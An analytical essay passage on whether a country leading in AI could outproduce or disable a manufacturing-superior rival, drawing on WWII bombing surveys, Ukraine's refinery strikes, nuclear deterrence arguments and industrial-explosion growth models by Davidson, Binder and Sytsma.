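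| Synthetic oil | 316,000 tons a month | 17,000 tons in September 1944 | Slight |
| Rail freight | 900,000 wagons a week | 214,000 by March 1945 | None |

Germany's synthetic oil plants were too big and complicated to break up and move. The Allies attacked the largest, Leuna, 22 times in a year, with 6,552 bomber flights. It was partly running again about ten days after the first raid, and sometimes within two or three days of later ones, but the raids held it to an average of 9% of capacity. Germany used as many as 350,000 men to repair, rebuild and disperse its oil plants. In early 1945 it massed 1,200 tanks against the Russians on the Vistula, but they had no fuel and the Russians overran them. The oil plants also made nitrogen for explosives, and as output fell, Germany had to fill out its shells with rock salt.

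The Survey judged the attack on railways and canals to be the decisive blow to the German economy, because it cut off the coal that factories depended on. Heavy attacks began in September 1944, but total output held up until the end of November. An AI leader hoping to win within a few weeks could therefore wreck a rival's railways without reducing the rival's weapons output much in that time.

Germany's power grid was overstretched throughout the Second World War, and secret minutes show that German officials feared the Allies would find out. Destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40% of the country's generating capacity. The Allies never made the grid a target, partly because they mistakenly believed Germany could make up for losses in one area with electricity from another.

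### The blockade of Japan

Japan had to import most of its raw materials by sea. It entered World War II with about 6 million tons of merchant ships and added 4.1 million, but by the end 8.9 million tons had been sunk or badly damaged, over half of it by submarines. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the loss of imports would have left war production 40–50% below its 1944 peak by August 1945, even if no bomb had hit a factory.

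American bombers also hit Japan's factories. By July 1945, output in a sample of damaged plants was 27% of its peak, but output in undamaged plants had also fallen, to 54%. Many bombed refineries had no oil left to refine, and many steel mills lacked ore. The Survey concluded that the Americans had largely destroyed the Japanese economy twice, once by cutting off imports and once by bombing.

China would be much harder to blockade. It imports a lot of oil and iron ore by sea, but it also mines its own coal and has land borders with Russia and Central Asia. Blockades also work slowly. Japanese war production didn't start to decline until late 1944, nearly three years after Pearl Harbor, though the submarine campaign was weak at first. In a war over Taiwan, a blockade might not take effect until after the period when Chinese factories would matter most.

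### Russian refineries and Ukrainian workshops

Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries resemble the campaign against Leuna, but use drones instead of heavy bombers. The attacks resumed in late October 2026 after an energy ceasefire collapsed. Meduza's *Reuters: Ukraine has knocked out 30% of Russia's oil refining capacity* (2026) reports that they disrupted nine of Russia's 35 largest refineries within a week. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026) reports that the number of disrupted refineries had reached 15 by 18 November and that refining had fallen 45% since late October.

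Russia can process 930,000 tonnes of crude a day and was processing about 700,000 before Ukraine's new drone attacks. A 45% cut would leave about 385,000, or 41% of capacity, though *From Rostov to Perm, Ukraine's drones attacked 15 Russian refineries in November* (Zoria, 2026) puts refining at about half of capacity in mid-November. Either way, Ukraine reduced Russia's refining despite having a much smaller industrial base and no control of the air. Its drones reached as far as Perm, in the Urals. The Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say* reports fuel shortages in some regions. But the refining figures cover only a few weeks, and Russia may repair the plants quickly if the attacks stop.

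Arms plants seem to have withstood attacks better than refineries, which are easy to find and full of fuel. Ukraine has attacked the complex at Yelabuga where Russia builds Shahed-type drones, yet in late 2025 Russia was still launching such drones almost every night.

Russia has bombed Ukraine's power grid and industry since 2022, but Ukrainian drone production has grown enormously. Production is spread among many small firms, whose workshops can move. Dispersal also saved Germany's aircraft industry, and it is much easier for drones than for bombers. It helps less against power cuts, but one generator can keep a small workshop going.

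The effect of the 2026 war on Iran's factories is harder to judge. The steep fall in Iranian missile launches came within a week, far too soon for lost production to be the main cause. Destroyed launchers, frightened crews or a decision to save missiles could each explain the drop. Iran was also launching less when fighting resumed in July, which could reflect either damage to its factories or smaller stocks.

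### What could AI add?

AI could help choose targets. The Allies' mistake about the German power grid was a failure of intelligence, and a system that could combine satellite images, trade records and intercepted messages might have caught it. Choosing targets well can greatly reduce the bombing needed. The Survey estimated, with hindsight, that 650 bomber flights could have broken Japan's rail system into five isolated zones by hitting a ferry, some tunnels, and 19 bridges and other weak points. Guided bombs would have cut that to about 110 flights.

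Schweinfurt is a reason not to expect too much from using AI to choose targets. The planners identified a real bottleneck and hit it, but they didn't know how many bearings Germany had in stock or how quickly its engineers could do without the usual ones. AI would need the same kind of information, and much of it may not exist in any one place. The Pentagon can't identify all of its own suppliers, so the United States would probably struggle to identify all of China's.

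Hacking could hit many factories at once without using up missiles. AI models can already build cheap attacks on a web browser, but stopping a factory is much harder, and past cyber operations have mostly achieved less than expected.

If an attack only shuts down a factory's computers, engineers can restore them from backups, perhaps in days or weeks. If it makes machines damage themselves, as the Stuxnet worm did to Iranian centrifuges, the factory needs new machines. Such attacks have to be tailored to each plant's equipment, so wrecking a hundred different factories is much harder than wrecking a hundred identical ones, though AI might greatly reduce the work of tailoring them. The leader's best attacks would also probably work only once, because the rival would look for the flaw afterwards and fix it.

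AI can also help defenders find and fix flaws. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon says he expects a leap in cyber offence to bring a leap in defence, with an unclear net effect if both sides have similar AI. But the two sides wouldn't be equal at first, because China's public models trail by four to seven months in hacking. A factory may also run old software for years because updating it means stopping production. So the leader's best chance is probably a single large attack at the start of a war. The rival could lose weeks of output across many industries, but the attack would be hard to repeat.

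### Reaching China's factories

Shipbuilding is probably the most exposed part of China's arms industry. Few yards are known to build warships, and nobody can hide a dry dock. But new warships take years to build, so losing the yards would matter mainly for repairs or in a very long war. Drone production would be much less exposed, because thousands of Chinese plants can make the parts.

Keeping plants closed would also use up American missiles. To take invented numbers, if the United States hit each of 100 Chinese plants with four missiles once a month, about half as often as the Allies attacked Leuna, it would use 400 missiles a month. After the first phase of the war with Iran, it had roughly 2,000 Tomahawks left worldwide, enough for five months if it fired none at other targets. China would shoot some of them down, and many inland plants would be out of range.

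Cheap long-range drones could make repeated attacks affordable, as they have for Ukraine. But their warheads are small, and while a small fire can close a refinery, machine tools in Germany often survived much larger bombs during the Second World War. The United States also has few bases from which such drones could reach China, and American factories would have to build the drones first. The leader would therefore still need its own industrial base to attack its rival's, except perhaps where it could disable factories by hacking.

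### Would nuclear weapons protect the factories?

China can threaten nuclear retaliation, which Germany and Japan could not. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove that protection by finding and destroying a rival's nuclear weapons before it used them. In *Situational Awareness* he cites the interception of "99%" of some 300 Iranian missiles fired at Israel as an example of what better missile defence can do. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would still get through, and each could destroy a city.

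Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to produce either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at nearly the same time. This involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. If there were 300 targets and each attack had an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all of them would be 5%. At 99.9% it would be 74%, which still leaves a one in four chance of nuclear retaliation.

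The target country can also make the problem harder by adding decoys, choosing movements at random, and keeping its command systems off the internet. Fearon mentions a suggestion that China could put missile submarines in Qinghai, a large inland lake, where American anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them. If missile defence improved, a state could use weapons that change course unpredictably, send underwater drones into harbours, or smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities in advance.

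All this would be dangerous and expensive and would take time, but it would not require better AI than the leader's. Fearon thinks the leader's fielding time would give the rival some time, because even a brilliant design has to go through factories, testing and training before it becomes a usable weapon. The drones and interceptors Aschenbrenner has in mind would take a while to build even with robot factories, and the rival might notice them before they were ready.

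Fearon shows that nobody could be confident beforehand that a disarming strike would work, not that it would fail. His case is therefore strongest against a leader that wants to be certain, and a desperate or reckless one might try anyway. He also concedes that he has no answer to some imaginable powers, such as AI that could control the minds of nearly everyone in a country. But with a lead of two to ten months and no superintelligence yet, his argument still seems a much better guide.

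If China's nuclear forces survived, they would limit attacks on its factories without ruling them out. Fearon describes war between nuclear powers as more like an auction than a wrestling match. Each side can raise the risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends partly on which side cares more about the stakes. A campaign that threatened to ruin China's economy might make its leaders more willing to raise that risk, because they would believe they had little left to lose.

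Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has hit refineries across Russia, and Russia hasn't used any of its thousands of nuclear weapons in reply. But Russia doesn't have to fear that Ukraine's drones are the start of an attempt to destroy those weapons. China could see American missiles flying deep into its territory as the start of such an attempt, especially if it thought American AI had recently become able to find its launchers. The United States might therefore attack coastal shipyards and leave inland plants alone, even if it had the missiles to hit both.

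### Attacks on the leader's own AI

The leader's AI industry is also a tempting target. According to Kreps and colleagues, American firms such as Nvidia design most advanced AI hardware, but its production depends on TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. This production is more concentrated than ball-bearing production ever was. TSMC's main plants would be in the middle of a war over Taiwan, and China could stop their exports with a blockade even if no missile hit the plants.

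Losing Taiwan's chip plants would mainly slow the growth of American computing power. Chips already installed in American datacentres would keep working for years, and engineers could run copies of a finished model at several sites. Strikes on the datacentres would do more immediate harm. Most are far from China, but distance protects them less than it used to. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields, and someone could try the same against an electrical transformer outside a datacentre.

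Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any AI project that might give a rival complete dominance. They think this threat could keep the peace, because no state would then dare to seek such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep a crisis from getting out of control, they want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build datacentres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to know what is going on inside them.

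Sabotage would depend on recognising a dangerous project in time. Spies might not be able to tell a model that will transform weapons research from one that will only succeed commercially. Karl Mueller, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the victim of covert sabotage may not know whom to punish, which makes such attacks harder to deter. He also thinks China might prefer to wait for American labs to produce results and then steal them. If so, sabotaging those labs would delay the results China hoped to steal.

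The effect of sabotage depends heavily on its timing. An attack that set American AI back by six months could erase most or all of the present lead. But if the attack came after the AI had finished designing a weapon, it would do little to stop American factories from building that weapon.

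## Could AI build the missing factories before the rival catches up?

The United States could reduce its disadvantage in production by slowing China's factories or by using its lead in AI to build more of its own. If AI could run a factory and the robots in it, the United States would no longer need millions of experienced workers to expand production. Aschenbrenner relies on this idea when he imagines billions of tiny drones.

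*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is named for a period of very fast growth in physical output, during which AI-run factories and robots build more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

### From guided workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect the first gains to come from people taking directions from AI. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them on each step and coordinate the whole plant. Davidson and Hadshar guess this could raise physical output about tenfold. Each worker might produce twice as much, better-run firms might produce three times as much, and the number of manual workers might double as AI took over office jobs.

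A tenfold gain would easily cancel China's threefold lead in manufacturing if the United States got it first, but the estimate looks too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates a much smaller gain from better management. A plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average one, and he thinks AI could close about a third of that gap. Output would then rise by about a sixth instead of tripling. Former office workers would also need machines to work with, and American factories became less productive for a while when they first adopted AI.

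In the next stage, robots replace the human workers. No single robot has to be able to copy itself. Some factories make parts for machines, those machines make parts for other machines, and the whole group can eventually produce everything it contains. From then on, the number of workers no longer limits growth. (Davidson and Hadshar also describe a later stage with microscopic machines, which might double in number within days or weeks.)

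### How fast could factories multiply?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. In 2022, American manufacturers' buildings and equipment were worth about twice the value they added that year. If manufacturers made only more factories and machines, they could therefore double their capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

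The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. But the robots would soon need new factories, and building those quickly is expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at roughly a year. They call their work a rough research note, and it is inconsistent on this point. In the main text they say the first doublings might take "on the order of a year", but in the appendix they conclude that these doublings would probably take a few years.

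Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses more detailed data and also gets about a year. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder starts with 2017 US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. Other tables show the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He uses both sets of tables to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it made everything it needed, including its robot workers.

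Binder's calculation assumes full automation, no other new technology, and an economy that reinvests everything it makes. If people consumed half of the output, the economy would double every 20 months. Replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two. The price of robots has little effect on the doubling time because they are a small share of what such an economy makes. In Part 3 of his technical series, Binder shortens the estimate to between four and eight months by letting factories change their methods, such as by doing without offices and using cheap machines that wear out sooner.

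All these rates describe an economy that has already reorganised itself for growth. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* finds that the United States would take years to reorganise, because it makes too little machinery and metal and too many consumer goods and services. If half of output were reinvested and construction delays averaged six months, energy production would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, since the country makes so little of them now.

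Most economists expect AI to add far less to growth than this. Binder argues that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, but that automating research alone might not. A country could therefore have AI that is far better at research than its rival's and still not start an industrial explosion.

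### When does a smaller base overtake a larger one?

Suppose the rival starts with k times as much industry as the leader. The leader's industry doubles every a years and the rival's every b years. After t years the leader has 2^(t/a) units of industry and the rival has k × 2^(t/b). The two are equal when:

- t = log2(k) ÷ (1/a − 1/b)

If the rival's manufacturing capacity grows at least as fast as the AI leader's, the leader never catches up. The table uses k = 3, roughly the ratio of China's gross manufacturing output to that of the United States.

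| Leader doubles every | Rival doubles every | Leader catches up after | Rival's lead after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 3.2 years | 2.5 to 1 |
| 1 year | Doesn't grow | 19 months | 2.1 to 1 |
| 4 months | 8 months | 13 months | 1.8 to 1 |
| 4 months | Doesn't grow | Just over 6 months | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 year | 10 months | Never | 3.2 to 1 |

In the first row, if China obtained equally good AI after six months, its industry would still be about 2.5 times as large as America's, down from 3 times. If both countries' industries then doubled every year, that ratio would stay the same. To catch up within six months, American industry would have to double in less than four months and keep growing at that rate, even if China's didn't grow at all. That is at the fast end of Binder's range, and he thinks the American economy would need several years of rebuilding before it could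 grow at full speed.

Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. This is true if both countries begin at the same size, but a country that began at a third of its rival's size would end up only a third larger than its rival.

The leader catches up much sooner if k is smaller. Measured by value added, China's manufacturing output is about twice America's, and at the growth rates in the first row the United States would catch up in two years. If Japan and Germany pooled their industry with America's, China's output would be about 1.6 times their combined output, and they would catch up in 16 months.

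A country preparing for war would also care more about machinery than about total output, and machinery could grow much faster at first. Even so, if the United States started with a third of China's machinery output and doubled it every four months while China doubled its own every eight, it would need 13 months to catch up. That is longer than the measured lead in AI, which is between two and ten months.

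### Could one country outgrow the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson explores a way for a leader to dominate through growth alone, without attacking anyone. With ordinary exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate stay the same relative size. But growth itself may speed up after AGI, because more output pays for more robots and better technology, which raise output again. Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

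- Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − c × Y0 × t)

Y0 is the economy's starting size and c reflects how good its technology is. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period. But it shows how a lead might widen. If a small economy takes two years to double, an economy three times its size takes eight months, and by then it is five times the size of the small one.

China has the larger manufacturing economy. If both countries had the same AI, this kind of growth would increase China's lead. The United States would need AI good enough to make its c three times China's just to stop falling further behind.

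Davidson is more optimistic about the United States because he measures size by GDP, and the country produces about a quarter of the world's. He argues that a country needs more than half to outgrow everyone else, since the others could trade and grow together. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. With its allies, it already has more than half. But GDP includes services such as haircuts and legal advice, which don't add to a country's capacity to build robots. In manufacturing, the United States, Japan and Germany together are still smaller than China.

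Davidson thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it worked hard to keep its technology from spreading. Other countries can take its products apart, train their models on the outputs of its models, or learn from what its companies announce. Those companies would also want to sell abroad, because AI is worth most where there are workers, factories and raw materials for it to direct, and most of those are outside the United States.

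Davidson gives the example of American AI telling German workers how to build robots with German machines. The first robots would then be in Germany and would build the next generation there. For this reason, he expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if America has a big lead in AI. The US government could ban companies from selling this kind of AI help abroad, but American companies would lose a lot of money, and Chinese ones might take their customers. Chinese companies already give away models that trail the best American ones by only a few months, so a ban might not delay German factories for long.

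### Would the rival copy fast enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, disagreed with Davidson about diffusion in an online exchange. He argued that if AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He also argued that leaks would become rarer, because fewer people would know the secrets and AI systems would be easier to keep quiet than people.

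Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, so copying should speed up as much as invention. Kokotajlo replied that during such an explosion, AI six months out of date might do research about 100 times more slowly than the leader's. Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow, but he expects improvements in AI software to run out eventually, after which the followers could get equally good AI. If the industrial explosion still had years to go, they would have time to catch up.

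Kokotajlo thinks the two explosions would overlap, and that physical growth would be so fast that the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful industry. He says that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. If he is right, China's present manufacturing lead would matter very little.

His argument is much stronger for progress at 100 times the normal speed than for anything measured so far. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twice the earlier pace, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders. The condition about attacks and blockades is also hard to satisfy in a contest between the United States and China, because each has reason to try both. Kokotajlo first made the point about leaks and spies in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*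 (2019), a longer argument that a lead can last. He later said the essay's argument contained a big mistake, but still relied on its section about leaks in his reply to Davidson.

### RAND's model of a lasting lead

RAND has studied when an early lead in AI would fade and when it would become permanent. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a leader and a follower, and tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI (x) and in how widely they use it (z). Leaving out limits on hardware and the leader's initial head start, the gaps change each year as follows:

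- change in x = λx × x + β × z
- change in z = ρ × x + λz × z

The two λ terms, λx and λz, are negative if the follower tends to catch up. β measures how much using AI helps a country improve its AI, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use. Even when both λ terms are negative, the gaps grow without limit if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. For example, if both λ terms are −0.2, their product is 0.04. The lead then fades if β and ρ are both 0.1, since their product is 0.01, but keeps growing if both are 0.3, since their product is 0.09.

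Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with different assumptions, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In roughly half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded, which depended on whether the advantage was self-reinforcing.

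These shares aren't real-world probabilities. In 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, λx was positive, which means better AI directly sped up further improvement. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so more than 60% of all runs assumed this effect from the start. The gap reached 100-fold without it in only 82 runs, nearly always because the leader kept reinvesting its extra income in hardware.

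The model also offers little evidence about a rival with more factories, because "hardware" in the model means computing power, datacentres and energy, and the follower never starts ahead in anything. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma suggests that China's ability to build infrastructure and put AI to wide use could give it an advantage without the best models. The 82 runs give this some support, since they show that reinvestment can sometimes sustain a lead without self-improving AI.

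The runs that reached a 100-fold gap took about ten years on average with self-improving AI, and longer without it. Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. The strongest response, which slows both the leader's research and hardware construction, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of those with it.

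### What would hold up the building?

Raw materials probably wouldn't run out soon enough to decide the outcome. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would barely slow growth. Oil is scarcer, and Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* that building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. But by the time either country had doubled its industry twice, it would probably be clear which one was ahead.

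Magnets could be a problem much earlier, because robots need many electric motors. At a rough guess of two kilograms of magnets per robot, ten million robots would need 20,000 tonnes, about 20 times what MP Materials expected to make in a year. Robots could use heavier motors without rare earths, or American robots could build magnet plants, but either would take time at the very start, when delays would hurt the United States most.

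Chipmaking might also be slow to expand. Binder doubts that this would limit growth, because chips are a small part of the physical capital an automated economy needs. A commenter on his work objected that more money may not quickly expand such a complex industry, whose machines take so long to make. The objection seems fair for the first few years, which matter most to whether AI could build the factories in time.

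Some jobs may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other tasks could do that one. This works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but less well for specialized work such as installing sonar in a submarine.

### Would China gain more from the same AI?

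The side with more machines gains more from the same improvement, as with software upgrades for drones. If AI raised output by 10% in both countries, China would gain about three times as much production as the United States.

China might also grow faster from the same AI. It leads in steel and industrial robots, so it would have less rebuilding to do before reaching full speed. Energy is the slowest important sector to expand, and China is already adding power plants faster than the United States. Binder cites Tesla's Shanghai plant, built in 168 days, as an example of how fast someone can build a large factory, and so do Davidson and Hadshar.

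Binder expects China's maximum growth rate to be somewhat higher than America's because its industry uses more labour and less machinery for the same output. Once robots made labour cheap, production of this kind would be easier to expand. He couldn't find reliable Chinese data to check this, but he finds that American production methods of the late 1940s, which also used more labour and less machinery, would have allowed growth more than twice as fast as today's methods.

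How fast a country's output grows also depends on how much it saves. In one of Binder's examples, two countries start equal, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces twice as much. No government would reinvest everything, but Chinese households already consume a small share of what the country makes, so China could probably put more into new factories without cutting living standards.

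America's main advantage in such a race would be its computing power, because every robot needs AI to control it. By Binder's central estimate, a server with eight Nvidia chips could replace about 130 workers. Doing the work of ten million factory workers would then take about 615,000 chips, which China could probably find even with a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. But the estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain is uncertain by a factor of thousands. If the true requirement were 100 times higher, China would need more than 60 million chips, and a shortage could leave many of its robots idle.
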